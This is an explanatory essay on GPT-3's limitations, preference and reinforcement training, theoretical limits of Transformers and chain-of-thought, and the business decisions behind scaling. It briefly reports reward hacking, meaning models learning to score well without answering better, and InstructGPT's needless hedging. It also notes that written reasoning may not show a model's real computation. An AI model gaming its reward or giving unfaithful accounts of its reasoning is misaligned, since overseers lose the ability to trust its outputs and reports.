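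Arithmetic depended on size even more. With examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, while the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only half of them right. GPT-3 also got 80% of three-digit additions right, about a quarter of four-digit ones, about a tenth of five-digit ones, and 29% of two-digit multiplications. Memorisation explains little of this, since the team found only 17 of its 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1.

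### The flaws that OpenAI listed

Brown and colleagues began the paper's section on limitations with GPT-3's behaviour. In long passages, GPT-3 repeated itself, contradicted itself and became incoherent. It had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. Even when given examples, it did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, or whether one sentence implies another.

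One suspected cause was that GPT-3 reads only from left to right. BERT had already shown the drawback of this, and Brown and colleagues expected that a two-directional model of the same size would do better after fine-tuning. They kept GPT-2's one-directional design because it can easily write and score text, and left a large model with the "best of both worlds" for later research.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes the pretraining objective as a more fundamental problem, which a two-directional model would share. The objective counts every token equally and turns every task into prediction, whereas a useful assistant might need to take actions towards a goal. A model that reads only text also has no experience of images or physical objects. For these reasons, the researchers expected pure prediction to reach its limits and proposed adding human judgements, rewards and images.

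GPT-3 also needed far more text than a person does. Its 300 billion training tokens come to about 210 billion words, at the paper's estimate of 0.7 words per token. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 4,800 years to read them. Brown and colleagues admitted they did not know whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in a prompt or only recognised tasks from its training. They thought unscrambling words was probably new to the model, while translation clearly came from the training text.

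Running the model was expensive. At two bytes each, its parameters take up 350 GB, more than the combined memory of ten 32 GB GPUs. Brown and colleagues suggested distillation, in which a small model trains on the output of a large one, but nobody had tried it at this scale. They ended with problems common to most neural networks: people cannot easily tell why the model gives an answer, its confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar input, and it reproduces the biases of its training text.

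Some critics had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Doubling the size of a recent model had gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, and they wrote that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues replied that the path looked promising, because GPT-3 had gained 8 points on the same test without being shown examples. They rejected the advice to stop scaling but agreed with much of the criticism, and cited the same critics when they listed the model's lack of experience beyond text as a flaw.

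### "Magnificently obsolete"

Branwen was more enthusiastic about the model but harsher about its design, calling it a "magnificently obsolete architecture from early 2018" that OpenAI had kept mostly because its engineers had already debugged the software. Branwen also said that GPT-3 was small and shallow compared with what was possible, trained on one kind of data, and predicted in only one direction. Branwen thought poor prompts and the splitting of text into tokens also lowered its scores, especially in arithmetic.

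Branwen took these faults as a reason for optimism, because if such a crude model could learn from examples, there was plenty of room to improve on it. Many faults of small networks also seemed to disappear as the networks and their training data grew. Branwen had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, but changed that view after GPT-3.

Branwen offered no evidence from inside OpenAI about its motives, and Brown and colleagues gave a different reason for keeping the design. Both reasons could be true. The scaling forecasts were a third reason, because they covered only the existing design. Calling the architecture obsolete was premature, since developers still use it. Most of the faults on Branwen's list concerned the data, the training objective and the way people used the model, and developers went on to change those.

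### Training on human preferences

A model that continues text does not necessarily do what its user asks. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI's first major fix was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They kept GPT-3's architecture, started from its pretrained weights, and added three stages of training with the help of about 40 contractors.

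In the first stage, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. Next, for 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. For each pair of answers its loss is:

loss = −log σ(r of the preferred answer − r of the other), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

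If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred answer's score and lowering the other's. In the last stage, the model wrote answers to 31,000 new prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning trains a system on rewards for what it does, without showing it the right answer.

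This training at first made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team greatly reduced the decline by mixing in next-word training on the kind of text the model first learned from.

The contractors then compared answers from different models. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. When the answer had to rely only on a given text, as in a summary, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Contractors who had not worked on the training data had similar preferences.

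The repair took less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute, with 4.9 petaflop/s-days for fine-tuning the largest model on written answers and 60 for reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that for their customers' tasks, this kind of work was a better investment than training a larger model.

InstructGPT could still accept a false premise in a question, and it hedged too much. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome was hard to predict. The team suspected that the model had learned to hedge because it had told the contractors to reward humility. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests, and it produced more toxic text when told to be biased. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward model could learn only this small group's preferences.

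### Training on answers that a program can check

A program can check some answers without a human judge, for example by comparing the result of a maths problem with the known solution or running code on test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks in an experiment called R1-Zero, which trained a large pretrained model further using only reinforcement learning, with no human-written solutions to imitate.

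At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A set of rules gave a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The algorithm then compared each answer's reward r with the other rewards for the same question:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, the others earn 0, and all have the correct format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, with limits on how much the model can change in one step.

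DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew from short replies to hundreds or thousands of tokens, in which the model checked its work and tried other approaches. Accuracy and length both jumped after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, when the team doubled the maximum length of an answer.

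The method depends on pretraining more than DeepSeek's phrase "pure reinforcement learning" suggests. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a starting model that is sometimes right, and pretraining had supplied one that solved about one problem in six.

Checkable rewards also leave out much of what people want. R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions, and it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added human-style examples and reward models like InstructGPT's. It did not use learned rewards for reasoning tasks, because a model can learn to score well without answering better. On general tasks, it used them only in the last 400 of the final 1,700 training steps.

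### From two-digit sums to open problems

GPT-3's arithmetic was one of its easiest weaknesses to mock. The mathematician Daniel Litt recalled in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that three years earlier AI systems "could not reliably add two numbers". By the summer of 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

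Research mathematics followed within about a year. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%. Only a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others. The average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in compute.

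On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt it and several independent programs had checked it, as the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

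Such a checker makes some of GPT-3's flaws matter less. A language model may still make mistakes, and its developers may not know how it reached a step, but the checker will reject a wrong step. Most work has no such checker. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, warns that the skill may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would fit a training method that works best where a program can mark the answers.

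### What became of each flaw

| Flaw listed in 2020 | State in late 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats itself and loses the thread | Largely removed at the lengths GPT-3 could handle | Larger training sets, longer context windows, later training stages |
| Reads only from left to right | Still there, worked around | Reading scores rose without a change of direction |
| Counts every token equally in pretraining | Worked around | Later stages reward whole answers |
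| Predicts instead of pursuing goals | Worked around | Reinforcement learning |
| No experience beyond text | Partly worked around | Many models also train on images, but few learn from physical interaction |
| Needs too much text | Still there | Developers use far more text than in 2020 |
| Expensive to run | Made cheaper | Smaller models do the same work, though long reasoning uses up part of the saving |
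| Hard to interpret | Still there | Models write out reasoning, and programs can check some results |
| Biased and badly calibrated | Still there | Preference training reduced toxic text, with little effect on bias |

Brown and colleagues suggested that reading only from left to right was one reason for GPT-3's poor results on RACE, a school reading test. Chinchilla, a smaller model that also reads from left to right, later scored 82.3% on the high-school part. The two teams may have posed the questions differently, but Chinchilla's score suggests that reading direction wasn't the main cause of GPT-3's low scores.

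Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as GPT-3. The need for so much text is a flaw that developers worked around by collecting more, which is possible only as long as there is more good text to collect.

Distillation lowered the cost of reasoning, as small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output reasoned better than their original versions. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens to reach one answer, so the answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap.

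Interpretability has improved least relative to what people now ask of these systems. Readers can inspect R1's written reasoning, but that reasoning is also output the model learned to produce, and it doesn't necessarily show the calculation that led to the answer.

### Was prediction enough?

Brown and colleagues were right that prediction alone would not be enough. The remedies they named are now standard. One of them, reinforcement learning, raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME fivefold without further pretraining.

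Enlarging pretraining nevertheless kept improving language models for years after the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples came from size, and Chinchilla's gains also came from pretraining. Later fixes relied on abilities from pretraining too. InstructGPT followed instructions about computer code and in other languages, although such prompts were rare in its fine-tuning data. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 less often when GPT-3's prompt included examples, which suggests that GPT-3 already had part of the ability and fine-tuning made it easier to use.

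The disagreement is largely about what it means to hit a limit. OpenAI had not reached a limit in loss even with GPT-4.5, but on some tasks pretraining was already less useful for the money than other methods in 2022. It is harder to say how much each part contributed to the mathematics of 2026, because the companies publish little about how they train their best models. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with the prompts that produced them.

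The repairs could be added to a finished model for a small fraction of its cost, so nobody had to have them ready before paying for GPT-3. This made OpenAI's decision in 2020 much safer than it looked. Perceptron researchers in the 1960s had no such option because they could not train hidden units at all. A flaw in GPT-3's architecture would have been more serious, since fixing it could have meant pretraining a new model.

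## Proved limits of the Transformer and the effect of step-by-step output

OpenAI found most of GPT-3's flaws by observing its failures, but critics of the Transformer also had a mathematical argument. About a year before GPT-3, Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that attention alone cannot handle certain simple problems once the input is long enough, unless the network grows with the input.

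### What Hahn proved

One of the problems was parity, which was already known to be hard for the perceptron. The string 1011011, for example, has five ones, so its parity is odd. Parity also matters in language, because a statement with several nested "it is not true that" clauses keeps its original meaning only if the number of clauses is even. Hahn's other problem was to check that two kinds of brackets close in the right order, as in ([]) but not ([)].

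His strictest result covers hard attention, in which each attention operation reads only the position with the highest score. He assumed that the numbers of layers and attention operations stay fixed as the input grows, but he put no limit on the size or precision of the weights. The proof fixes a small share of the bits at values that draw the first layer's attention, so that the layer reads almost none of the others. After this is repeated for each layer, the output depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the length of the string. A long enough string therefore contains a bit that has no effect on the output, even though flipping it changes the correct answer.

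Hahn proved a weaker limit for real Transformers, which use soft attention, a weighted sum over all positions. Changing one of n symbols changes the network's final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the simplest case, an attention operation weights every position equally and so computes the share of ones. Flipping one bit changes that share by 0.14 in the string 1011011, but by only 0.001 in a string of 1,000 bits. If the rest of the network responds smoothly to its inputs, its predictions for strings with odd and even numbers of ones become almost the same as the strings get longer, and its loss rises towards that of random guessing. The network could still give the right answer a slightly higher probability every time. Hahn explained that proving a limit for soft attention as strong as the one for hard attention would settle a major open problem in the theory of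 computation.

An LSTM can solve parity at any length, because it only has to remember whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. But Hahn did not consider his theorems conclusive evidence against practical systems. For any maximum length, a large enough Transformer can classify every string up to that length correctly. People also struggle with deep nesting, as in "The boots that the plumber that the landlord hired left beside the boiler are muddy", so ordinary text contains little of it.

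### A Transformer that solves parity in one pass

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set the weights of a two-layer soft-attention Transformer by hand so that it computes parity, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even, for strings of any length. The first attention layer computes the share of ones in the string. At each position, a small network compares this share with the position's number divided by the string's length, and marks the position whose number equals the count of ones, which is position 5 for 1011011. The second attention layer checks whether the marked position is odd or even.

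Chiang and Cholak's network was right on every string they tried, up to 1,000 bits, but with the low confidence Hahn had predicted. When n, the number of bits plus one start marker, is even, the final score is within 2/n² of zero. This gives the right answer a probability of about 0.508 for seven bits and about 0.5000005 for 999 bits. They removed the problem with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector. It can magnify a tiny difference, which breaks Hahn's smoothness assumption.

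Their design also requires the length of the string in advance, which a left-to-right language model does not have. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) removed this requirement with a four-layer design that works from left to right. They also proved that one layer cannot compute parity. Flipping any of the n bits changes the parity, but for a function that one layer can compute, the average number of bits whose flip changes the output grows only a little faster than the square root of n.

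Trained Transformers still failed at parity in experiments by Chiang and Cholak and by Altabaa and colleagues. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) argued that this happens because weights that compute a function like parity lie in a very steep valley of the loss, where a slight change ruins the result, and training rarely settles there.

### The price of parallel computation

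In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) replaced Hahn's assumption about attention with the milder assumption that the number of bits in each stored value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to number the positions. They then proved that a circuit of threshold gates can simulate any such Transformer. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The circuit may be wide, but the number of gates between input and output stays fixed as the input grows.

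Threshold gates can count, so this limit does not rule out parity. The harder cases involve many steps, each of which depends on the one before. For example, someone tracking five cups through hundreds of moves has to know their current order to work out their order after the next move. Most theorists believe that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve this problem for long sequences, but nobody has proved it. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), strong lower bounds were unknown even for threshold circuits of depth three in June 2026.

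Merrill and Sabharwal traced the limit to the Transformer's main advantage, its parallelism, because information passes through only as many stages as there are layers. They speculated that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. If so, switching to another architecture that trains as fast would not help, and a company would have to choose between cheap training and deep sequential computation.

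### Writing down the running total

A model that answers immediately has to combine all seven bits of 1011011 in one pass through its layers. If it first writes the parity of the bits so far, one token at a time, each step is easy:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running parity (1 = odd) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

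Each new entry is the exclusive-or of the previous entry and the next bit, which a small network with a hidden layer can compute. The network has to learn four cases instead of 128 possible strings, and a longer string adds steps without making any step harder. The written tokens serve the same purpose as a recurrent network's memory.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such intermediate tokens add. The gain depends on how their number grows with the input length n:

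| Intermediate tokens | For n = 1,000 | What a Transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most what threshold circuits of fixed depth can |
| In proportion to log n | About 10 | At most slightly more, with no known problem where it helps |
| In proportion to n | About 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed set of states can, including parity and the cups |
| In proportion to n² | About 1 million | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
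| Any fixed power of n | | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a power of n |

For the cups, the model looks up the order it wrote last and the next move, then writes the new order. The proofs that a Transformer can do these things assume an idealised form of attention and a normalisation step slightly more general than the usual one. The upper limits also hold for the ordinary design. Merrill and Sabharwal warned that their result shows what a Transformer could do with suitable weights, but does not guarantee that training will find them.

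The 2022 limit still holds for a single pass, but it does not apply to a model that reads its own output. Both earlier papers noted this exception. Hahn cited a proof that Transformers can imitate any computer if there is no limit on how many tokens they write, and Merrill and Sabharwal wrote that a model conditioning on its previous output falls outside their setup. GPT-3 generated all its text this way. The theorem therefore applied when testers asked GPT-3 for an immediate answer, but not to every use of the same network. A critic who cites such a theorem has to check which use it covers.

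### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Engineers found the remedy, step-by-step output, by experiment before theorists had measured its power. When OpenAI's code-writing model Codex was tested in 2021 on programs that chained simple text operations, each extra operation cut its success rate by a factor of two to three, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026). Also in 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", which raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include the reasoning as well as the answer. It required no change to the model's weights or architecture.

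*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* analyzed more than 100 papers, added new experiments on 14 models, and found that written steps helped mainly in mathematics and symbolic problems. They made little difference or did harm on questions of common sense or factual knowledge. This roughly fits the theory, since recalling a fact does not require a long series of dependent steps.

From 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before every answer, largely by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 came first, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in early 2025. Researchers still disagreed about whether the written reasoning contributes to the answer, because meaningless filler tokens had produced part of the gain in some experiments. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) analysed this question in terms of circuits in *Ceiling of a Task*. If someone replaces the finished reasoning with text that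 does not depend on it, the model has only a fixed number of passes left, so its accuracy cannot exceed the best a shallow circuit could achieve, however the model was trained.

They tested this on sequences like the moves of the cups. Small Transformers trained to write each intermediate result solved every length from 8 to 128 moves, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased what the models had written. Erasing the reasoning of larger reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, cut their accuracy on school mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did.

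The mathematics result is weaker evidence than the sequence result. Nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on competition problems, so the drop shows that these models depend on their written reasoning, but not that every possible model would. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, which also suggests that the answer is often easy to read off the finished text. Even where the model does its computation through the tokens, the theorem does not require them to make sense to a human reader.

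### The limits and costs that remain

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that with hard attention, the reasoning for parity must grow in proportion to the length of the string. Otherwise, some bits could again have no effect on the model's answer. In their experiments with strings of up to 500 bits, Transformers still succeeded when they wrote only every second or third running total, but not when they skipped many more. Writing meaningless dots instead helped much less, even when there were far more dots than input bits.

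Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, reached a similar result for other problems with a different idealisation, which limits how much information can pass from one part of the text to another in a single step. One of the problems is majority, or whether ones outnumber zeros. Suppose a string is cut in two. To work out the parity of the whole, the right half needs a single bit from the left half. To work out the majority it needs a count, which takes more bits as the string grows. In their model, parity is therefore easy and majority needs written reasoning in proportion to the input, while work on trained networks suggests the reverse:

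| Setting, without written steps | Parity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, fixed number of layers | Impossible | Impossible |
| Soft attention, fixed number of layers | Possible | Possible |
| Limited communication per step | Possible | Impossible |
| Trained Transformers | Fail on long strings | Learn it at moderate lengths |

The theorems are correct, but they describe three different simplified machines, none of which matches what training produces. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore also tested commercial models. GPT-5.2's use of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input on all three of their problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers set the token budget too low. Both models used far more tokens than the theoretical minimum, so developers can probably shorten the reasoning, but only by a constant factor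 on problems of this kind.

Models also have trouble with reasoning longer than any they trained on. To add bit 400 to a running total, a model has to find bit 400 among hundreds of similar tokens, and a method learned on short strings may not work there. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved, under an idealised account of learning, that this difficulty largely cancels the theoretical gain from step-by-step output. If the vocabulary is fixed, a Transformer is guaranteed to extend its reasoning to any length only on problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth can already solve.

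One remedy is to change how the steps are written. Each item gets its own label, which the model can search for, and the steps record only changes of value. With an unlimited supply of labels, the guarantee covers everything a computer can do. This format also improved results for Transformers trained from scratch and for existing language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Adding labels takes much less work than designing a new network, but it requires knowing which format suits the problem.

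Longer reasoning also takes more computation. To write the running parity of 1,000 bits, a model generates 1,000 tokens, and for each one attention covers the input and everything written so far. Each attention operation in each layer therefore makes about 1.5 million comparisons, three times as many as for reading the input. For 10,000 bits, it makes about 150 million. Amiri and colleagues mention cases in which a reasoning model used millions of tokens on a single task.

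Step-by-step output also has to be generated one token at a time, which brings back the sequential processing that the Transformer's designers had removed. Pretraining is still fast, but reinforcement learning loses some of that speed because the model has to write its answers before they can be rewarded.

Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that the field needs alternatives, such as new architectures or better use of tools. A tool is enough for parity, because a model that can run code needs only a few lines to count the ones in a file of a million bits. In 1969, Minsky and Papert cited such a short program as evidence against the perceptron, which had no way to use it.

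## Who backed scaling, who held back, and why

The theorems and lists of flaws were public, and several companies could have paid for GPT-3 much more easily than OpenAI. In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 employees and about 600 GPUs. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, an AI laboratory inside Google, had around 100,000 GPUs. He gave these figures in emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, while Musk, another co-founder, was suing the company. OpenAI chose which emails to release, but they were written at the time and include forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

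### The backers' case

In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas", and that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that large clusters had previously helped laboratories only by running many separate experiments, which he considered a small advantage. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs, so one experiment could be 100 times larger than on a single machine and take about as long.

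A month later he added an argument from history. Neural networks were among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, and he wrote that they had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware. He still thought that several ideas were missing, such as how a system that can count could use that ability to learn multiplication. But he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to finish the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. He was arguing that more compute would help researchers find the right algorithm, which is a weaker claim than that scaling up an existing one would be enough.

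Sutskever's plans also had little to do with language models. He put his hopes in a robot hand, the video game Dota 2 and self-play, where programs improve by competing with each other. He predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing open theorem and convincing chatbots would exist. The chatbots arrived roughly on time, the theorem took years longer, and robotics is still unsolved. He was right that compute would matter but wrong about which field would benefit from it first.

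Sutskever later said the field had lacked data, compute and "conviction" that existing methods would work if someone combined them at a large enough scale. Amodei, who met him shortly before OpenAI started, told Patel that one of the first things Sutskever said to him was "the models, they just want to learn". Amodei had seen steady gains from scale in speech recognition, which suggested to him that the pattern was general, and he then saw it again in Dota and robotics. In robotics, which many people considered a counterexample because data were so scarce, he looked at how performance changed within the data that existed.

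He wrote the idea down in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he described it to Patel in 2026, clever new methods matter very little, and only about seven things matter much:

- the amount of compute
- the amount of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale, such as predicting text or earning rewards
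- two conditions, normalisation and conditioning, that keep the numbers inside the network stable during training

Amodei dates the document to 2017 but also says GPT-1 had just come out at the time, which happened in June 2018. The date affects how much foresight to credit him with. In 2017 he would have been extrapolating mainly from speech, games and robots, while by the summer of 2018 he also had the language model that, by his own account, convinced him.

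Amodei remembers rewards being on the list from the start, so the later success of reinforcement learning fits his hypothesis. Including rewards also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a developer who has trouble with prediction can switch to another objective and still be scaling. Architecture is not on the list, yet in 2023 Amodei said that if the scaling laws stopped, one reason could be that the architecture was not quite right. He thought an LSTM would have followed a different slope because it cannot attend to distant text as a Transformer can. Branwen guessed otherwise in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, writing that even recurrent networks would probably have worked, though less efficiently.

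The best-known statement of the case for scaling is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, because this helped immediately and was satisfying. As computation became much cheaper, general methods that could use more of it, namely search and learning, overtook the hand-built ones. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs designed around human ideas of good play.

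The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that people still used their ingenuity but had moved it elsewhere. Engineers designed the network structures that made image recognition work, and others chose and labelled the data. The Transformer supports both views. It has much less built-in knowledge of grammar than older systems, but attention is a human invention, and the Transformer won out partly because it suited the available hardware. Sutton's lesson was a reason to prefer general methods to hand-written rules like Cyc's, but it was no help in choosing between general methods and did not specifically favour language models. Sutton has since become sceptical of language models. Patel, who interviewed him, paraphrased one possible objection, that a system with a human-like ability to learn would not need billions of dollars' worth of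 data and specially built exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei answered that the exercises are meant to produce general skill, as broad web text did for GPT-2, rather than to cover every task.

Even the backers of scaling were less sure than their slogans suggested. Amodei recalled that when he saw the scaling results in 2019, he put the odds that scaling would lead to something like human-level ability at about "50/50", which was still far higher than almost anyone else's estimate. The next model was a safer bet, because OpenAI could forecast its loss. After GPT-3 he was unsure again, and wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than continuing to enlarge the model.

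### Why Google and DeepMind did not go first

In 2020, Branwen attributed the difference between the laboratories to their beliefs. Branwen thought OpenAI held the strong scaling hypothesis, the view that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. DeepMind, according to Branwen, held a weak version, in which researchers still have to invent the right algorithms one by one, somewhat like rebuilding a brain module by module, and compute helps them search. DeepMind would spend heavily once it had a method that scaled, as with its Go programs, but it would not stake everything on one simple network.

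In Branwen's view, Google Brain was too practical. It built some very large models, but mostly for products such as Google Translate. OpenAI could not match Google's money or DeepMind's staff, so it could not have won by copying DeepMind's approach. If scaling had failed, OpenAI would have trailed its rivals anyway and would "have no regret".

Branwen's account was an outsider's inference, and later evidence supports only parts of it. OpenAI really was short of hardware. But in a July 2017 email, Sutskever wrote about missing ideas and the search for algorithms, which is close to the position Branwen attributed to DeepMind. OpenAI probably came to believe the strong version of the scaling hypothesis gradually, as its language models improved.

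Branwen also underestimated DeepMind. In an October 2020 update to the essay, Branwen noted that no model had come near GPT-3 in the five months since its release and described OpenAI's competitors as too set in their ways to catch up in time. According to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind began training Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, the following month. It announced the model only a year later. DeepMind thus started a larger model about half a year after GPT-3's release, which suggests that it had the means and was waiting for evidence.

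Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford University in December 2025 that Google had not taken the Transformer seriously enough after publishing it, had invested too little in compute for it, and had been afraid to offer chatbots to the public because they say foolish things. Branwen does not give the last reason. Google had more to lose than a small laboratory from a program that made things up, because people relied on its search engine for facts. Brin was speaking long after the outcome was clear, though, and a founder may find it easier to admit to caution than to having misjudged the technology.

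Baidu measured the scaling trend more than two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws, but it did not build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Having the evidence was not enough without managers willing to act on it.

### Microsoft changes its mind

OpenAI needed outside money, so in 2019 it set up a company under its nonprofit parent that could accept investors, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million, half a percent of that sum, so the main expense was the supercomputer and the staff.

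Microsoft had turned down bigger deals with OpenAI before. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents that Musk's side had selected and filed in his lawsuit. They show that in 2017 OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs to train its Dota player. A Microsoft executive told the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the cost made it a "non-starter", and Google got the work. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all in on OpenAI now* reported that in January 2018 OpenAI wanted another $35 million to $50 million of computing credits. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that he was "highly skeptical" of an imminent breakthrough and could not tell what Microsoft would gain. He also complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

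By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind, and he explained why to Nadella and Bill Gates in an email thread that later became a court exhibit, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). He had dismissed the game-playing systems as stunts, but he took notice when the same laboratories used their infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Although Google had published BERT's design, Microsoft needed about six months to train the larger version because its own systems were inadequate. Google was meanwhile putting similar models into its products, and one measure of question answering in Google Search that Microsoft tracked had just risen by 10 percentage points. Scott wrote that he "got very, very worried".

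He and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, then asked the board for the billion dollars. GeekWire reported from the trial that Scott warned in an appendix to the request that, without OpenAI, Microsoft had "gaps in experience and talent". Gates wanted the company to build its own models. Nadella testified that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on Transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives.

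Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, did not need to believe the strong scaling hypothesis to invest. It mainly wanted to catch up with Google, whose success with BERT had worried it, even though OpenAI had decided not to use BERT's design. Microsoft also wanted a demanding customer that would show it what its cloud service lacked, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, cloud revenue would far exceed the return on the investment.

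When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in spring 2026, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella called his company's investment in OpenAI a "calculated risk", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). GeekWire reported that he also called it a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford separate supercomputers for OpenAI and its own teams. Planning documents from early 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion, but Nadella said the return could as easily have been zero. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes him as saying that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk".

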